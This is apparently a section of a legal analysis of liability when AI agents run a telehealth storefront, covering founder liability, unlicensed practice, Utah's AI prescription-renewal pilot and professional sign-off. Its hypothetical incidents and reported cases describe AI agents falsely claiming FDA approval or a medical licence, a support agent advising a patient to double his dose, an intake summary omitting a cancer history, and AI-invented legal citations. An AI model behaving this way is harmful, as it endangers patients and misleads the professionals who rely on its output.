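Gallagher's defence is that affiliates were responsible for much of the misleading advertising. A company can be liable under the FTC Act for an advertisement it did not write. In *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a federal appeals court held an affiliate network liable for its affiliates' use of fake news sites to promote weight-loss products, because the network knew of the deception and had the authority to control it. Under the Endorsement Guides, advertisers should also instruct and monitor their endorsers, and act when endorsers break the rules.

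A founder who pays affiliates and never looks at their work can still argue that she did not know what they were doing. *James v. Medvi*, a federal case filed in California in March 2026, challenges this argument. In Keeler's summary, the theory is that MEDVi pays affiliates for each lead or customer, benefits from their unlawful emails and keeps "plausible deniability" by leaving the work to them. The email attached to the complaint was sent from an address made up of a meaningless string of letters at a US web domain, and it gave the sender's postal address as "123 Wellness Blvd, Healthtown, USA".

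James may not need to prove that MEDVi avoided knowledge. He sued under a California statute on deceptive commercial email, and in *Hypertouch v. ValueClick* (2011) a state appeals court held that an advertiser can be liable for affiliates' emails it did not send or know about. The statute allows $1,000 for each email, up to $1 million per incident, but a court must reduce both limits to a tenth if the advertiser had careful procedures to prevent violations. A founder therefore benefits from supervising affiliates. Plaintiffs still bring such claims, including one against a finance company in December 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *'Spamvertising' class action targets J.G. Wentworth*).

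This kind of liability falls on the company. To hold Gallagher personally liable, a plaintiff or regulator would need evidence of what he knew or did, such as proof that he received complaints, continued payments after a warning or approved the website's notice about AI doctors.

Gallagher's personal assets are already at risk for a different reason. He personally guaranteed MEDVi's payments under its contract with The Offer, a Canadian affiliate agency, which sued MEDVi in December 2025 over two unpaid invoices totaling $1,061,535. A MEDVi competitor, Remedy Meds, had bought the agency's business in August, and by early September MEDVi had removed the agency's tracking software from its sites. Gallagher swore in a declaration that MEDVi "has the funds to pay the due balance but chooses not to." In early March 2026 the judge granted orders that allow The Offer to secure the full amount before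 trial against MEDVi's property and, because of the guarantee, Gallagher's.

These were the latest developments when Keeler wrote in April 2026, and neither *James* nor *The Offer* appears to have produced a reported judgment since. A California judge may grant an attachment order only if the claim is more likely than not to succeed, but the order is not a final judgment.

So the affiliate agency has a claim on Gallagher's own assets that MEDVi's customers lack. The agency could ask for a guarantee before it did any work, whereas a customer who buys a drug online accepts the seller's terms and has no chance to ask for one.

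### Four ways to reach money outside the company

The table compares the main ways for an injured customer to obtain money that the company itself cannot or will not pay.

| Route | What the customer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Participation in a tort | Proof that the founder's own careless or dishonest conduct caused the harm | She may have few assets |
| Veil piercing | Proof that she misused the company as a separate person, and that respecting it would be unjust | Courts look for abuse, not just sole ownership |
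| Personal guarantee | Her signed promise to pay the company's debt | Customers almost never have one |
| Insurance | A policy that covers the claim | Exclusions, limits or no policy at all |

Participation is the best basis for a claim against the founder by the man in incident B, who was hospitalised after the support agent told him to double his dose. An officer is personally liable for a tort that she commits, directs or authorises, and in many states this includes her own negligence when it causes physical injury. In a large company, a patient may have trouble finding an executive who was involved closely enough in the mistake to be liable, but this founder wrote the support agent's instructions herself, so any carelessness in them was hers as well as the firm's. Her lawyer could reply that she owed a duty only as the company's manager, but that argument is weaker when the harm is bodily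 injury than when it is lost money.

Veil piercing means a court disregards the company's separate existence and makes the owner pay its debts. In California, the plaintiff must show that the company and owner had no real separation and that holding only the company liable would be unfair. Courts look at whether the owner mixed her money with the company's, gave it too little capital for its risks, or treated its property as her own. If a founder's bookkeeping agent pays her rent from the company's account, that payment is such evidence even if she didn't notice it.

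Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 US cases found that courts pierced the corporate veil in roughly 40% of them, and in about half of those involving a company with a single shareholder. Courts did so less often in tort cases than in contract cases. The figures cover only reported decisions, so they do not give the odds for an ordinary claim, but they suggest that a company does not reliably protect its sole owner from personal liability.

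Insurance can pay a patient even if the founder has no money. But policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and since January 2026 US insurers have been able to use a standard form to exclude injuries arising from generative AI from general liability cover. Orrick notes that directors' insurance and companies' promises to cover executives' losses have traditionally given executives some protection. But a one-founder company cannot keep such a promise once it runs out of money.

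### When the company is empty

A telehealth storefront may own little besides a website, some customer data and a bank balance. If it becomes insolvent, lenders with security over its property collect first, and injured patients share what is left with other unsecured creditors. Creditors can sometimes recover money that the founder withdrew while the company was insolvent or to keep it out of their reach. It is much harder for them to recover profits she withdrew while the company was financially healthy and before anyone was hurt.

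Regulators also face this problem. The Justice Department wrote that Zealthy's "available liquidity will fall short of its exposure in this litigation". Van Alstin notes that the asset freeze the department requested could extend to some of Robertson's personal assets. By then many banks and payment processors had dropped Zealthy, and the department alleges that Zealthy formed new corporations to stay in business. Courts can act before a company's money disappears. In a 2026 case over health plans, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued a *Sealed Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order With Asset Freeze* that appointed a receiver before the defendants, who included individuals, had been heard.

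A court that has already held the founder personally liable can pursue her savings. Frank Romero, who ran an online face mask seller called Trend Deploy, did not comply with a 2023 judgment against him over undelivered masks. The FTC reports that a settlement in August 2025 required him to turn over what remained in his bank and retirement accounts, and that the agency sent payments to customers in July 2026.

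Personal bankruptcy may release the founder from a judgment for negligence, but generally not from a debt for money obtained by fraud. In *Bartenwerfer v. Buckley* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a woman could not discharge a debt that arose from fraud by her husband, who was also her business partner, even though she had not known about the fraud. It is unclear whether the same rule applies when an AI agent makes the false statement, because fraud normally requires intent and the law does not recognize intent in an AI agent.

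### Does "I never saw it" help in incident A?

In incident A, the founder did not see her advertising agent's false claim of FDA approval until it had run for two weeks. Her ignorance does not protect the company, because the claim was plainly misleading and section 5 of the FTC Act does not require intent. It also gives her little protection from an injunction, because she had full authority over the agent. However, a court in Florida or Georgia might follow the Corpay decision and require some knowledge on her part.

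The founder's lack of actual knowledge of the claim helps her most if the FTC wants her to pay. Clarke avoided liability for the "fuel only" advertisements because the FTC could not connect him with them. To make the founder pay, the agency would have to show that she was recklessly indifferent or deliberately avoided knowing. Its best evidence would be that she knew regulators had repeatedly warned telehealth firms about implying FDA approval and still let an agent publish health claims that nobody checked. A jump in sales on the day the advertisement appeared would be a reason to investigate, but it could have many innocent causes. If she had silenced an alert about the claim, the FTC would have a strong case.

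This gives a founder an incentive to read less, since every report she opens may become evidence against her. Clarke's complaint data and internal reports helped make him liable on the other four counts. Courts can reduce the incentive by treating a founder's decision not to monitor a known risk as reckless indifference, but the FTC would still have to prove that she recognised the risk.

The FTC would also need a legal basis for collecting money. A false claim of approval is not a fake review, so the agency might have to take the slow route. If the firm sells the drug by subscription, the FTC could try ROSCA, arguing that the firm failed to disclose an important term, the drug's lack of approval. The government made a similar argument about undisclosed data privacy terms in the Cerebral case. A court might reply that approval is a fact about the drug, not a term of the sale.

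State law is more dangerous for her. California prohibits advertising claims that the advertiser knows, or with reasonable care should know, are misleading. Someone who never checks her advertisements will struggle to meet that standard. The state would have to show that she took part personally, but she wrote the agent's goal and controlled everything it published. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so if 1,000 Californians bought the drug because of the advertisement and the court counted each sale as a violation, the total could reach $2.5 million. California law also bars insurers from paying such penalties in cases brought by the state.

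Other states can also act on the same facts. Mintz's *The Old, the New, and the Unknown* reports that Connecticut's attorney general sent warning letters to weight-loss spas in December 2025, some over claims that compounded injections were FDA-approved. Utah goes further by addressing AI directly. Under its statute, a business cannot escape consumer-protection liability because generative AI made the statement.

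## When intake and support become the practice of medicine

Anyone at a telehealth firm may book an appointment or trace a late parcel, but only a licensed professional may diagnose a disease or prescribe a drug for it. A person who does either without a licence can break the law even if the advice was sound and nobody was hurt. The founder of the example firm has given her agents nearly all of the work, but not the decision to prescribe, so she needs to know which of their tasks the licensing laws cover.

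### Where the line runs

State statutes define the practice of medicine broadly. In New York, it means diagnosing, treating, operating on or prescribing for a disease, injury or other physical condition. California's statute uses much the same verbs and defines diagnosis as an attempt "by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever" to find out whether someone has a disorder. That definition is broad enough to cover diagnosis by software, and it also covers free advice.

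Lawmakers rarely define administrative work, though two recent AI laws give examples. California's AB 3030 requires clinics to put a disclaimer on AI-written messages about a patient's health unless a licensed professional has read them, but it exempts messages about scheduling, billing and the like. Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy lets therapists use AI for appointments, billing and messages about logistics, as long as the messages contain no therapeutic advice.

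Many of a telehealth agent's tasks fall between clearly administrative work, such as sending a billing reminder, and clearly medical work, such as prescribing, and no statute classifies them. The table applies the general definitions of the practice of medicine to these tasks, though several of the resulting classifications could be disputed.

| Task | Likely status | What could change the answer |
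|---|---|---|
| Collecting a history | Administrative | The agent picks its own questions to work out what is wrong |
| Summarising the history for a clinician | Administrative | The agent drops facts it rates as medically unimportant |
| Screening for exclusions | Administrative if a clinician wrote the list | The agent decides whether an unlisted condition matters |
| Explaining a label | Administrative | The agent applies the label to the patient's own symptoms |
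| Advising on a missed dose | Depends on the question | The printed instructions do not cover the patient's situation |
| Changing a dose | Medical | A clinician has already ordered the change |
| Renewing a prescription | Medical | The state has waived its rules |

A task usually becomes the practice of medicine when it involves a judgement about a particular patient that no clinician has made. Under Wegovy's label, for example, a patient who has missed one injection should take it if the next is more than two days away, and otherwise skip it. An agent that repeats this is passing on printed instructions. But a patient who has missed a month may need to restart at a lower dose, depending on how well he tolerated the drug, and an agent that decides this is treating him.

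The example firm has less room to answer dosing questions than a seller of Wegovy. Compounded semaglutide has no FDA-approved label, so the support agent would have to rely on the pharmacy's instructions or borrow another product's. Patients often draw compounded doses from a vial with a syringe, and in 2024 the FDA warned that some had injected five to 20 times the intended amount. An agent's mistake in converting milligrams into syringe markings could put a patient in hospital, even though the conversion is only arithmetic.

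Incident C also involves a task that looks clerical but may not be. An intake agent that flags every family history of medullary thyroid carcinoma because a clinician told it to is carrying out her decision. But if the agent left out the mother's cancer because it had rated the cancer unimportant, it made a clinical judgement.

### Who answers when software crosses the line

Licensing statutes forbid a person to practise medicine without a licence, and a company is a legal person, so a state can take legal action against the company that runs the agent. In California the offence carries a fine of up to $10,000 and possible imprisonment, and anyone who aids or abets it faces the same penalties. A prosecutor could argue that the founder practised medicine herself, using the agent as her tool, or that she aided her company in doing so. Aiding an offence ordinarily requires knowledge of it, which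 would be hard to prove if she never read the messages. A medical board could not impose its usual sanction on her, because she has no licence to suspend.

Pennsylvania's medical board tested this approach on 1 May 2026, when it sued Character Technologies under a decades-old statute (Duane Morris, *No AI Law, No Problem*). The company runs Character.AI, a platform on which users create chatbot characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When he wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, the chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him for medication, and it replied that this was within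 its remit as a doctor. It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number.

The board is seeking an injunction, which Pennsylvania law allows without proof that anyone was harmed. No court appears to have ruled on the request. The complaint relies mainly on the false claim to a licence, since the statute forbids unlicensed people both to practise and to present themselves as authorised to do so. A ruling for the board would therefore not settle whether an agent may give dosing advice if it never claims to be a doctor. Character Technologies might also argue that a user, not the company, created Emilie. The founder of the example firm could not make that argument, because she wrote her agents' instructions herself.

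The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) thinks regulators in virtually every state could use their licensing laws in this way. A coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America made this complaint in June 2025, when it asked the attorneys general and mental health boards of all 50 states to investigate therapy chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio (Consumer Federation of America, *Consumer Advocates Demand Investigation into Blatant Deception by AI Companies*). But other states' suits have not centred on licensing. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026 over harm to children, and its suit includes an allegation that chatbots posed as licensed professionals (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026, *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*). Florida sued OpenAI that June under consumer-protection law, alleging that the company's promotion of ChatGPT led users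 to believe it could diagnose medical conditions.

Some states have passed laws specifically against presenting AI as a clinician. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop or deploy AI. It bans titles and phrases, in advertising and in the system's output, that imply a licensed human is giving the advice. The licensing boards can enforce it, and each banned phrase is a separate violation. Tennessee's SB 1580, in force since July 2026, forbids developers to advertise that an AI system can act as a licensed mental health professional.

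Illinois went further in August 2025 by forbidding companies to offer therapy through AI, even if they disclose that no human is involved. Penalties run up to $10,000 per violation, but the law covers only mental health. A weight-loss firm whose support agent signs its messages "Dr Amy" would probably break AB 489. If the agent introduced itself as software and then recommended a dose, California would have to rely on its general ban on unlicensed practice.

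### When the software is a medical device

States license the people who practise medicine, while the FDA regulates the products they use. Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted several kinds of software, including programs for scheduling, billing and other administrative support. It also exempted some clinical decision support, which means software that helps professionals decide about a patient's care. Such software qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

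- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It makes its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA somewhat relaxed its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. For instance, the agency now generally tolerates tools that give a professional a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. But Etkin and Joralemon note that the guidance assumes a supervised clinical setting, not a chatbot that advises patients on its own.

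The example firm's intake agent probably qualifies for this exemption, because its summaries go to a clinician who can open the full questionnaire. The support agent does not qualify when it recommends a dose, because it writes directly to patients. The founder could reply that she intended it to be a help desk, and a maker's intention matters here, but her reply would become less convincing the more dosing questions she allowed it to answer.

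The FDA normally reviews a device for the particular use its maker claims. This suits a program that reads X-rays better than one that will answer whatever a patient types. In 2026 the agency also discussed judging generative AI by its competency, which would bring device regulation closer to how states examine doctors. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) think AI that prescribes should meet standards like those for human doctors. An exam could establish that a model recommends the correct dose, but it would be worse at establishing whether the model detects when a patient has left something out. The developer might also replace the model soon after it passed.

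### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has gone furthest in letting AI do work that normally requires a licence. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company for one to three years. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions.

A patient confirms that she is in Utah, answers questions about her health and pays $4. Doctronic's chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either sends a renewal of up to 90 days to a pharmacy or refers her to one of the company's doctors. About 190 drugs qualify, including ones for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the AI from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment plans or handling controlled substances. Doctronic also left out injectables,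 so the example firm's weekly semaglutide would not qualify. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, co-founder Matt Pavelle says he hopes to add GLP-1 drugs later.

In the first phase, a doctor must authorise every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Deseret News (2026) reports that this phase ends when the system has renewed at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes. Accounts of the second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare describes checks on a 10% sample, while Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes doctors reviewing the next 1,000 requests in each group after the system has handled them. On either account, a wrong renewal could reach a patient before a doctor had seen it. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

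In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and in 97% either the first doctor or a second one did. These rates may overstate how well the AI did. The second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about something important.

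The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would make the service more convenient but give doctors fewer chances to catch errors.

Later data were less favourable. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals under review, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. The state has begun its own review with ten volunteer clinicians. It had earlier reported no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months, when doctors were still authorising every prescription.

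Members of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news, and in spring 2026 the board asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", as quoted in Awesome Capital's *Utah Medical Board Wants AI Doctor Program 'Immediately Suspended'* (2026). The state refused but later set up a joint working group with the board. In October, the state went beyond renewals and authorised AI to issue first-time acne prescriptions, with a doctor reviewing each one, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

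As long as a doctor authorises each renewal, she is accountable for it under her licence, as she is for any other prescription. In the later phases, nobody takes on that accountability. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI and, according to the company's account in Fortune (2026), holds it to the same legal standards as a doctor. An injured patient may therefore have money to claim, but Doctronic's terms could make claiming it harder. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, the terms deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. Utah's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but it is unclear how far the terms restrict them in practice. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out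 who is liable, mostly because nobody has yet brought the question to them.

### The federal bill

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, which require a prescription to come from a practitioner "licensed by law". The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. They regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Other telehealth firms may find this argument awkward, because a storefront whose agent gives dosing advice will want to deny that the agent practises medicine. That denial weakens its answer if the FDA calls the agent a device.

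The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025 and Congress has not passed, would settle whether federal law lets AI prescribe. It would count an AI system as a practitioner if the state had authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. A medical board would then have no human prescriber to discipline. The bill contains no rule on liability, so a patient harmed by a prescription would have to sue the companies that made and ran the system under ordinary state law.

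Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services themselves. The state could at least revoke such a licence, and a company whose whole business depended on it would have good reason to avoid losing it.

### Did the support agent in incident B practise medicine?

The man in incident B wrote that he had stopped losing weight, and the support agent told him to double his dose. The firm's best defence depends on what his clinician had prescribed. Clinicians normally raise semaglutide in steps, and the first two steps on Wegovy's schedule each double the dose, from 0.25 mg to 0.5 mg and then to 1 mg. If the clinician had already ordered the next step and it was due, the agent was reminding the patient of the clinician's decision, as a receptionist might.

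The firm could also argue that the agent never claimed to be a doctor and only supplied information. It could point out that nobody accuses a diet book's publisher of practising medicine when a reader follows the book's advice, and argue that a court should be slow to extend a criminal statute to a new kind of publication.

The comparison with a book is weak because a book gives every reader the same text, whereas the agent answered one patient's question about his own treatment. Etkin and Joralemon cite an experiment in which lay participants could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers and rated both similarly trustworthy. This patient had even more reason to trust the answer, because it came from the firm that had supplied his drug. He described a problem, and the agent chose a remedy and told him to use it. If an unlicensed employee had done the same, few lawyers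 would doubt that she was treating him, whatever her job title.

The firm itself was probably practising medicine. Nothing in the facts suggests that a clinician had ordered a higher dose, and the agent recommended one because the man had stopped losing weight, not because a scheduled increase was due. The answer would be different if the prescription had already included the increase. The point is untested, since Pennsylvania's suit concerns a chatbot that claimed to have a licence.

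This conclusion would help a medical board obtain an injunction against the firm, probably without proving what the founder knew. It could also help the patient's negligence claim. In New York, unlicensed practice that causes an injury is itself prima facie evidence of negligence, so the firm would have to explain why its conduct was careful. Convicting the founder personally would be harder because proof that she knew is lacking.

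## What a licensed professional's signature certifies

No clinician took part in incident B, but in incident C one signed the prescription. The intake agent had left the mother's thyroid cancer out of its summary, and the clinician did not open the full questionnaire. Whether she failed in her duty depends partly on what her signature was supposed to mean. A professional who signs a document may be making any of three statements:

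- I did this work.
- I supervised the people who did it.
- I checked the result.

Someone who only checks a finished bridge design may spot a wrong figure but never learn which loads the designer decided to ignore.

Utah's statute on engineers' seals, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets an engineer seal a plan that he prepared himself or that an employee, subordinate, associate or drafter prepared under supervision. He may also seal a plan that he only reviewed, but the review must be thorough and a licensed engineer or architect must have prepared the plan. An AI agent has no licence, so a Utah engineer who sealed an agent's plans would have to argue that he had prepared them himself with a tool, or that he had supervised the agent as he would a drafter.

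### Engineers

State rules commonly forbid an engineer to seal plans unless he was in "responsible charge" of the work. The Alabama Administrative Code defines this as "direct control, personal supervision of, and legal responsibility for" the work. Under the North Carolina Administrative Code's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023), an engineer who delegates work must:

- have and use the authority to change or reject it while it is in progress as well as at the end
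- know the project's scope, limits and special requirements personally
- be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions
- accept full responsibility for the work

The engineer also has the burden of proving that he was in charge, so he must keep calculations and drawings. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects (2025) says a similar rule is meant to prevent "plan stamping", in which a licensee joins at the end of a project and only adds a seal.

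An engineer who breaks these rules can be suspended from practice. In November 2025 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors suspended a Houston engineer for two years, the second on probation, and fined him $2,000. He had sealed work that he had neither done nor directly supervised, and had helped an unlicensed person or business practise engineering.

Engineers may use AI. In a 2025 position statement, NCEES, the national council of the state licensing boards, calls AI a tool to assist professional judgement and tells engineers to check its output independently. The statement appears in the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but it is not law in Idaho. The 2025 AI guidelines of the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors are stricter.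 They require an engineer to control the data that goes into the AI and to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Under these guidelines, an engineer can use AI to save time on a calculation she could do without it, but not to produce a design beyond her own ability. This keeps her competent to judge the result, although it may rule out safer designs that no human could have worked out.

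In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical engineer who used AI to draft a report on groundwater contamination, then checked the facts against journal articles. He also used AI to draft plans for changes to the site, but gave these only a cursory review, and his client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board accepted his checking of the report, though it criticised him for uploading the client's data without permission and for leaving out citations. It held that he had not been in responsible charge of the plans.

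The board quoted the society's policy that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, is not responsible charge. But the engineer had also checked the report after the AI drafted it. In practice, the two documents differed in how carefully he had checked them.

### Lawyers

A lawyer has different duties when she supervises an assistant's work than when she signs a court filing. Under Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer who supervises a nonlawyer must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the nonlawyer's conduct is compatible with her professional obligations. In 2012 the association changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", which makes the rule easier to apply to software.

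The American Bar Association advised in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that lawyers may use generative AI if they understand its limits reasonably well, and that how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts. If she has already compared the tool's summaries with a smaller sample of contracts and found them accurate, she may not have to read every contract herself. A clinician who relies on summaries of patients' questionnaires could make a similar argument.

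A lawyer who signs a court filing has less room to rely on others' work. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, she does not have to write the filing herself, but her signature certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual basis. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, one lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief that cited a nonexistent case and attributed invented quotations to real ones. Another lawyer read the drafts in full on the day they were due but relied on the drafters for the citations, and the lead lawyer never looked at them.

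The judge found that all five lawyers who signed the filings broke Rule 11, although only one knew that AI was involved. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* reports that she wrote that every signer had a "nondelegable duty" to make a reasonable inquiry. She released one of the five from further sanctions and punished the others in proportion to their roles. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a similar outcome in Delaware federal court, where three lawyers broke conduct rules over AI citations but a magistrate judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway.

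The closest legal parallel to incident C is *McCarthy v. United States Drug Enforcement Administration* (Judge Chung, 2026), in which a lawyer relied on AI summaries without reading the originals. His brief summarised eight earlier decisions by the agency to show that it had departed from its usual practice. A nonlawyer had supplied the AI summaries. Seven were seriously inaccurate, and the eighth described a decision that did not exist. The lawyer edited the wording and signed the brief. After the government listed the errors, he still did not look up the decisions, and called the mistakes "minor discrepancies".

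The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that he had breached his duty of competence because he had not read the decisions. It did not make the more serious finding that he had knowingly made false statements, because he may not have known, as a result, that the summaries were wrong. One judge dissented in part and would have punished him more severely. The majority issued a reprimand, but warned that fines would have been likely if the court had dealt with AI misuse before and had told him it was considering his competence. It also wrote that a lawyer does not need perfect summaries to avoid sanctions, and that reasonable efforts to check them at the start would have been enough.

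None of these rulings required a new law on AI. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit considered a special rule on AI but decided that its existing rules could deter misuse.

### Physicians and pharmacists

Physicians are often responsible for work they did not do. Physician assistants are licensed clinicians who can examine patients and prescribe. California defines supervising a physician assistant as overseeing the assistant's activities and accepting responsibility for them. The physician can be elsewhere but must be reachable by telephone or other electronic means during the examination. Medical assistants, who have no licence, may do only routine technical tasks, and the supervising clinician must ordinarily be on the premises. A physician who supervises badly risks discipline by the medical board and a malpractice suit.

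California therefore requires closer supervision of people with fewer qualifications. By that logic, an unlicensed intake agent should have a clinician close at hand, but the example firm's agent collects and summarises histories with no clinician involved until the end. Many states also limit how many physician assistants one physician may supervise at a time, but no comparable limit appears to exist for AI agents.

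The Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that physicians may use AI but remain responsible for their decisions. A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. This advice is harder to apply to AI summaries, because a clinician can question a recommended dose but can't tell from a summary alone that it omits a fact.

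A pharmacist has a separate duty to question the prescription, so a physician's signature does not excuse him. Under California's regulations, he may not dispense a prescription that contains a significant error, omission or irregularity, and must contact the prescriber to resolve it. For controlled substances such as opioids, federal regulations give him a "corresponding responsibility" to ensure the prescription serves a legitimate medical purpose. A state board can suspend his licence, and the Drug Enforcement Administration can revoke a pharmacy's registration. Pharmacists already use software that flags dangerous drug combinations, but they must still decide what to do about each alert.

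Semaglutide is not a controlled substance, so the federal duty does not apply in incident C. The state duty would not have helped the patient much either, because the prescription looked normal. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy had to warn a customer or her doctor when it knew that her allergies made the prescribed drug dangerous for her. The pharmacy in incident C did not know about the mother's cancer. If the firm had sent it the agent's summary, the pharmacist would have relied on the same incomplete information as the clinician, so the second signature would have added little protection.

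### Why sign-off was supposed to work

The traditional case for sign-off has three premises:

1. The signer knows the work well enough to recognise when it is unsafe.
2. Losing her licence would cost her more than she could earn by approving unsafe work.
3. She can refuse to sign without a serious loss.

If all three premises are true, a signature is good evidence that a competent person thought the work was safe. Each is less likely to be true when one person approves the output of many agents and earns more by approving it faster.

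**Knowledge.** The example firm's clinicians have two minutes for each request, so they know little about a patient beyond what is in the summary. A physician who has worked with the same nurse for years learns what the nurse tends to miss, but a developer can change the model behind an agent overnight, and what a clinician has learned about the agent may then no longer apply. However, each clinician sees 4,800 of the agent's summaries a month, so she could learn its habits faster than the physician learned the nurse's if she compared some of the summaries with the questionnaires.

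A licence is worth far more than a single fee, but the threat of losing it is a weak deterrent when discipline is unlikely, because the signer can gain a lot by working carelessly all year. Suppose the firm pays $10 for each request decided. At two minutes each, a clinician decides 4,800 requests a month and earns $576,000 a year. If reading the full questionnaire raised the time to six minutes, she would decide 1,600 a month and earn $192,000 a year, so carelessness earns her an extra $384,000 a year. If losing her licence would cost her $3 million in future income, the annual chance of losing it would have to exceed 12.8%, about one in eight, before careful work left her better off financially. These numbers are invented, and most clinicians have better reasons than money to be careful.

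One counterargument is that a signer who handles thousands of cases has her name on every mistake, so a board that investigates one complaint may uncover the whole pattern. If somebody does complain, the volume of cases would therefore raise her risk.

**Freedom to refuse.** If the firm pays for each decision, a clinician who refuses a request only has to spend time explaining why. If it pays for each prescription, she also loses the fee. Either way, she can refuse one patient more easily than she can refuse the pace of the work. If she slowed down to six minutes per request, the other four clinicians would each have to take on 800 more requests a month, and the founder could replace her. Professional rules can strengthen a signer's position. For example, when someone overrules a North Carolina engineer's judgement in a way that endangers the public, the engineer has to inform the client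 and any appropriate regulator. This rule helps with a dangerous instruction about one project, but an excessive workload may never involve a specific decision to report.

### Did the clinician in incident C commit malpractice?

Malpractice is negligence by a professional, so the patient must prove the same four things as the man in incident B. The clinician took on a duty of care when she decided whether to prescribe.

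Expert witnesses usually have to establish the standard of care, which is what competent clinicians would do in similar circumstances. Here an expert would start with the approved drug's label, which warns about family history. That warning makes just as much sense for a compounded version, so a competent prescriber would find out about the patient's family history before signing. The patient had already reported it, so the dispute would be over whether reading the summary was a reasonable way to find out.

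The clinician could argue that other telehealth prescribers also read only summaries. Courts give professional custom great weight in malpractice cases, but they do not always treat it as decisive. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held two ophthalmologists negligent for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple eye-pressure test that would have revealed her glaucoma. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40, but the court thought the test so cheap and harmless that reasonable care required it. Few courts have followed the decision. Similar reasoning could count against the clinician, who can open a questionnaire with one click, although reading 240 of them a day would take substantial time.

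Her better argument is that physicians rely on other people's notes every day. That can be reasonable when she has grounds to trust the notes, and she would have some grounds if she tested the agent on a sample, as in the bar association's contracts example. But a small sample can easily miss a rare omission. If the agent leaves out something important in one summary in 1,000, a clinician who checks 300 summaries has about a 74% chance of finding no such omission. She would have to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

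If nobody tested the agent, the clinician's reliance on it is a weak defence. The lawyer in *McCarthy* had more warning than she did, because the government had pointed out his errors, but he first made the same mistake of signing without looking at the originals. Her workload would not excuse her either, since a court would ask why she had accepted it. Her access to the full questionnaire probably exempts the intake agent from the rules on medical devices, but it also makes her failure to read the questionnaire harder to explain. She probably fell below the standard of care.

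That would not be enough to win damages, because the facts do not show that the patient has been injured, and most courts do not award damages for a risk alone. Even if she later developed the cancer, causation would be hard to prove. The label's warning is based mainly on thyroid tumours in rodents, and researchers have not established that semaglutide causes this cancer in people. About a quarter of cases of the cancer are hereditary, and a child of someone with the hereditary form has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, so the defendants would argue that the patient might have become ill without the drug.

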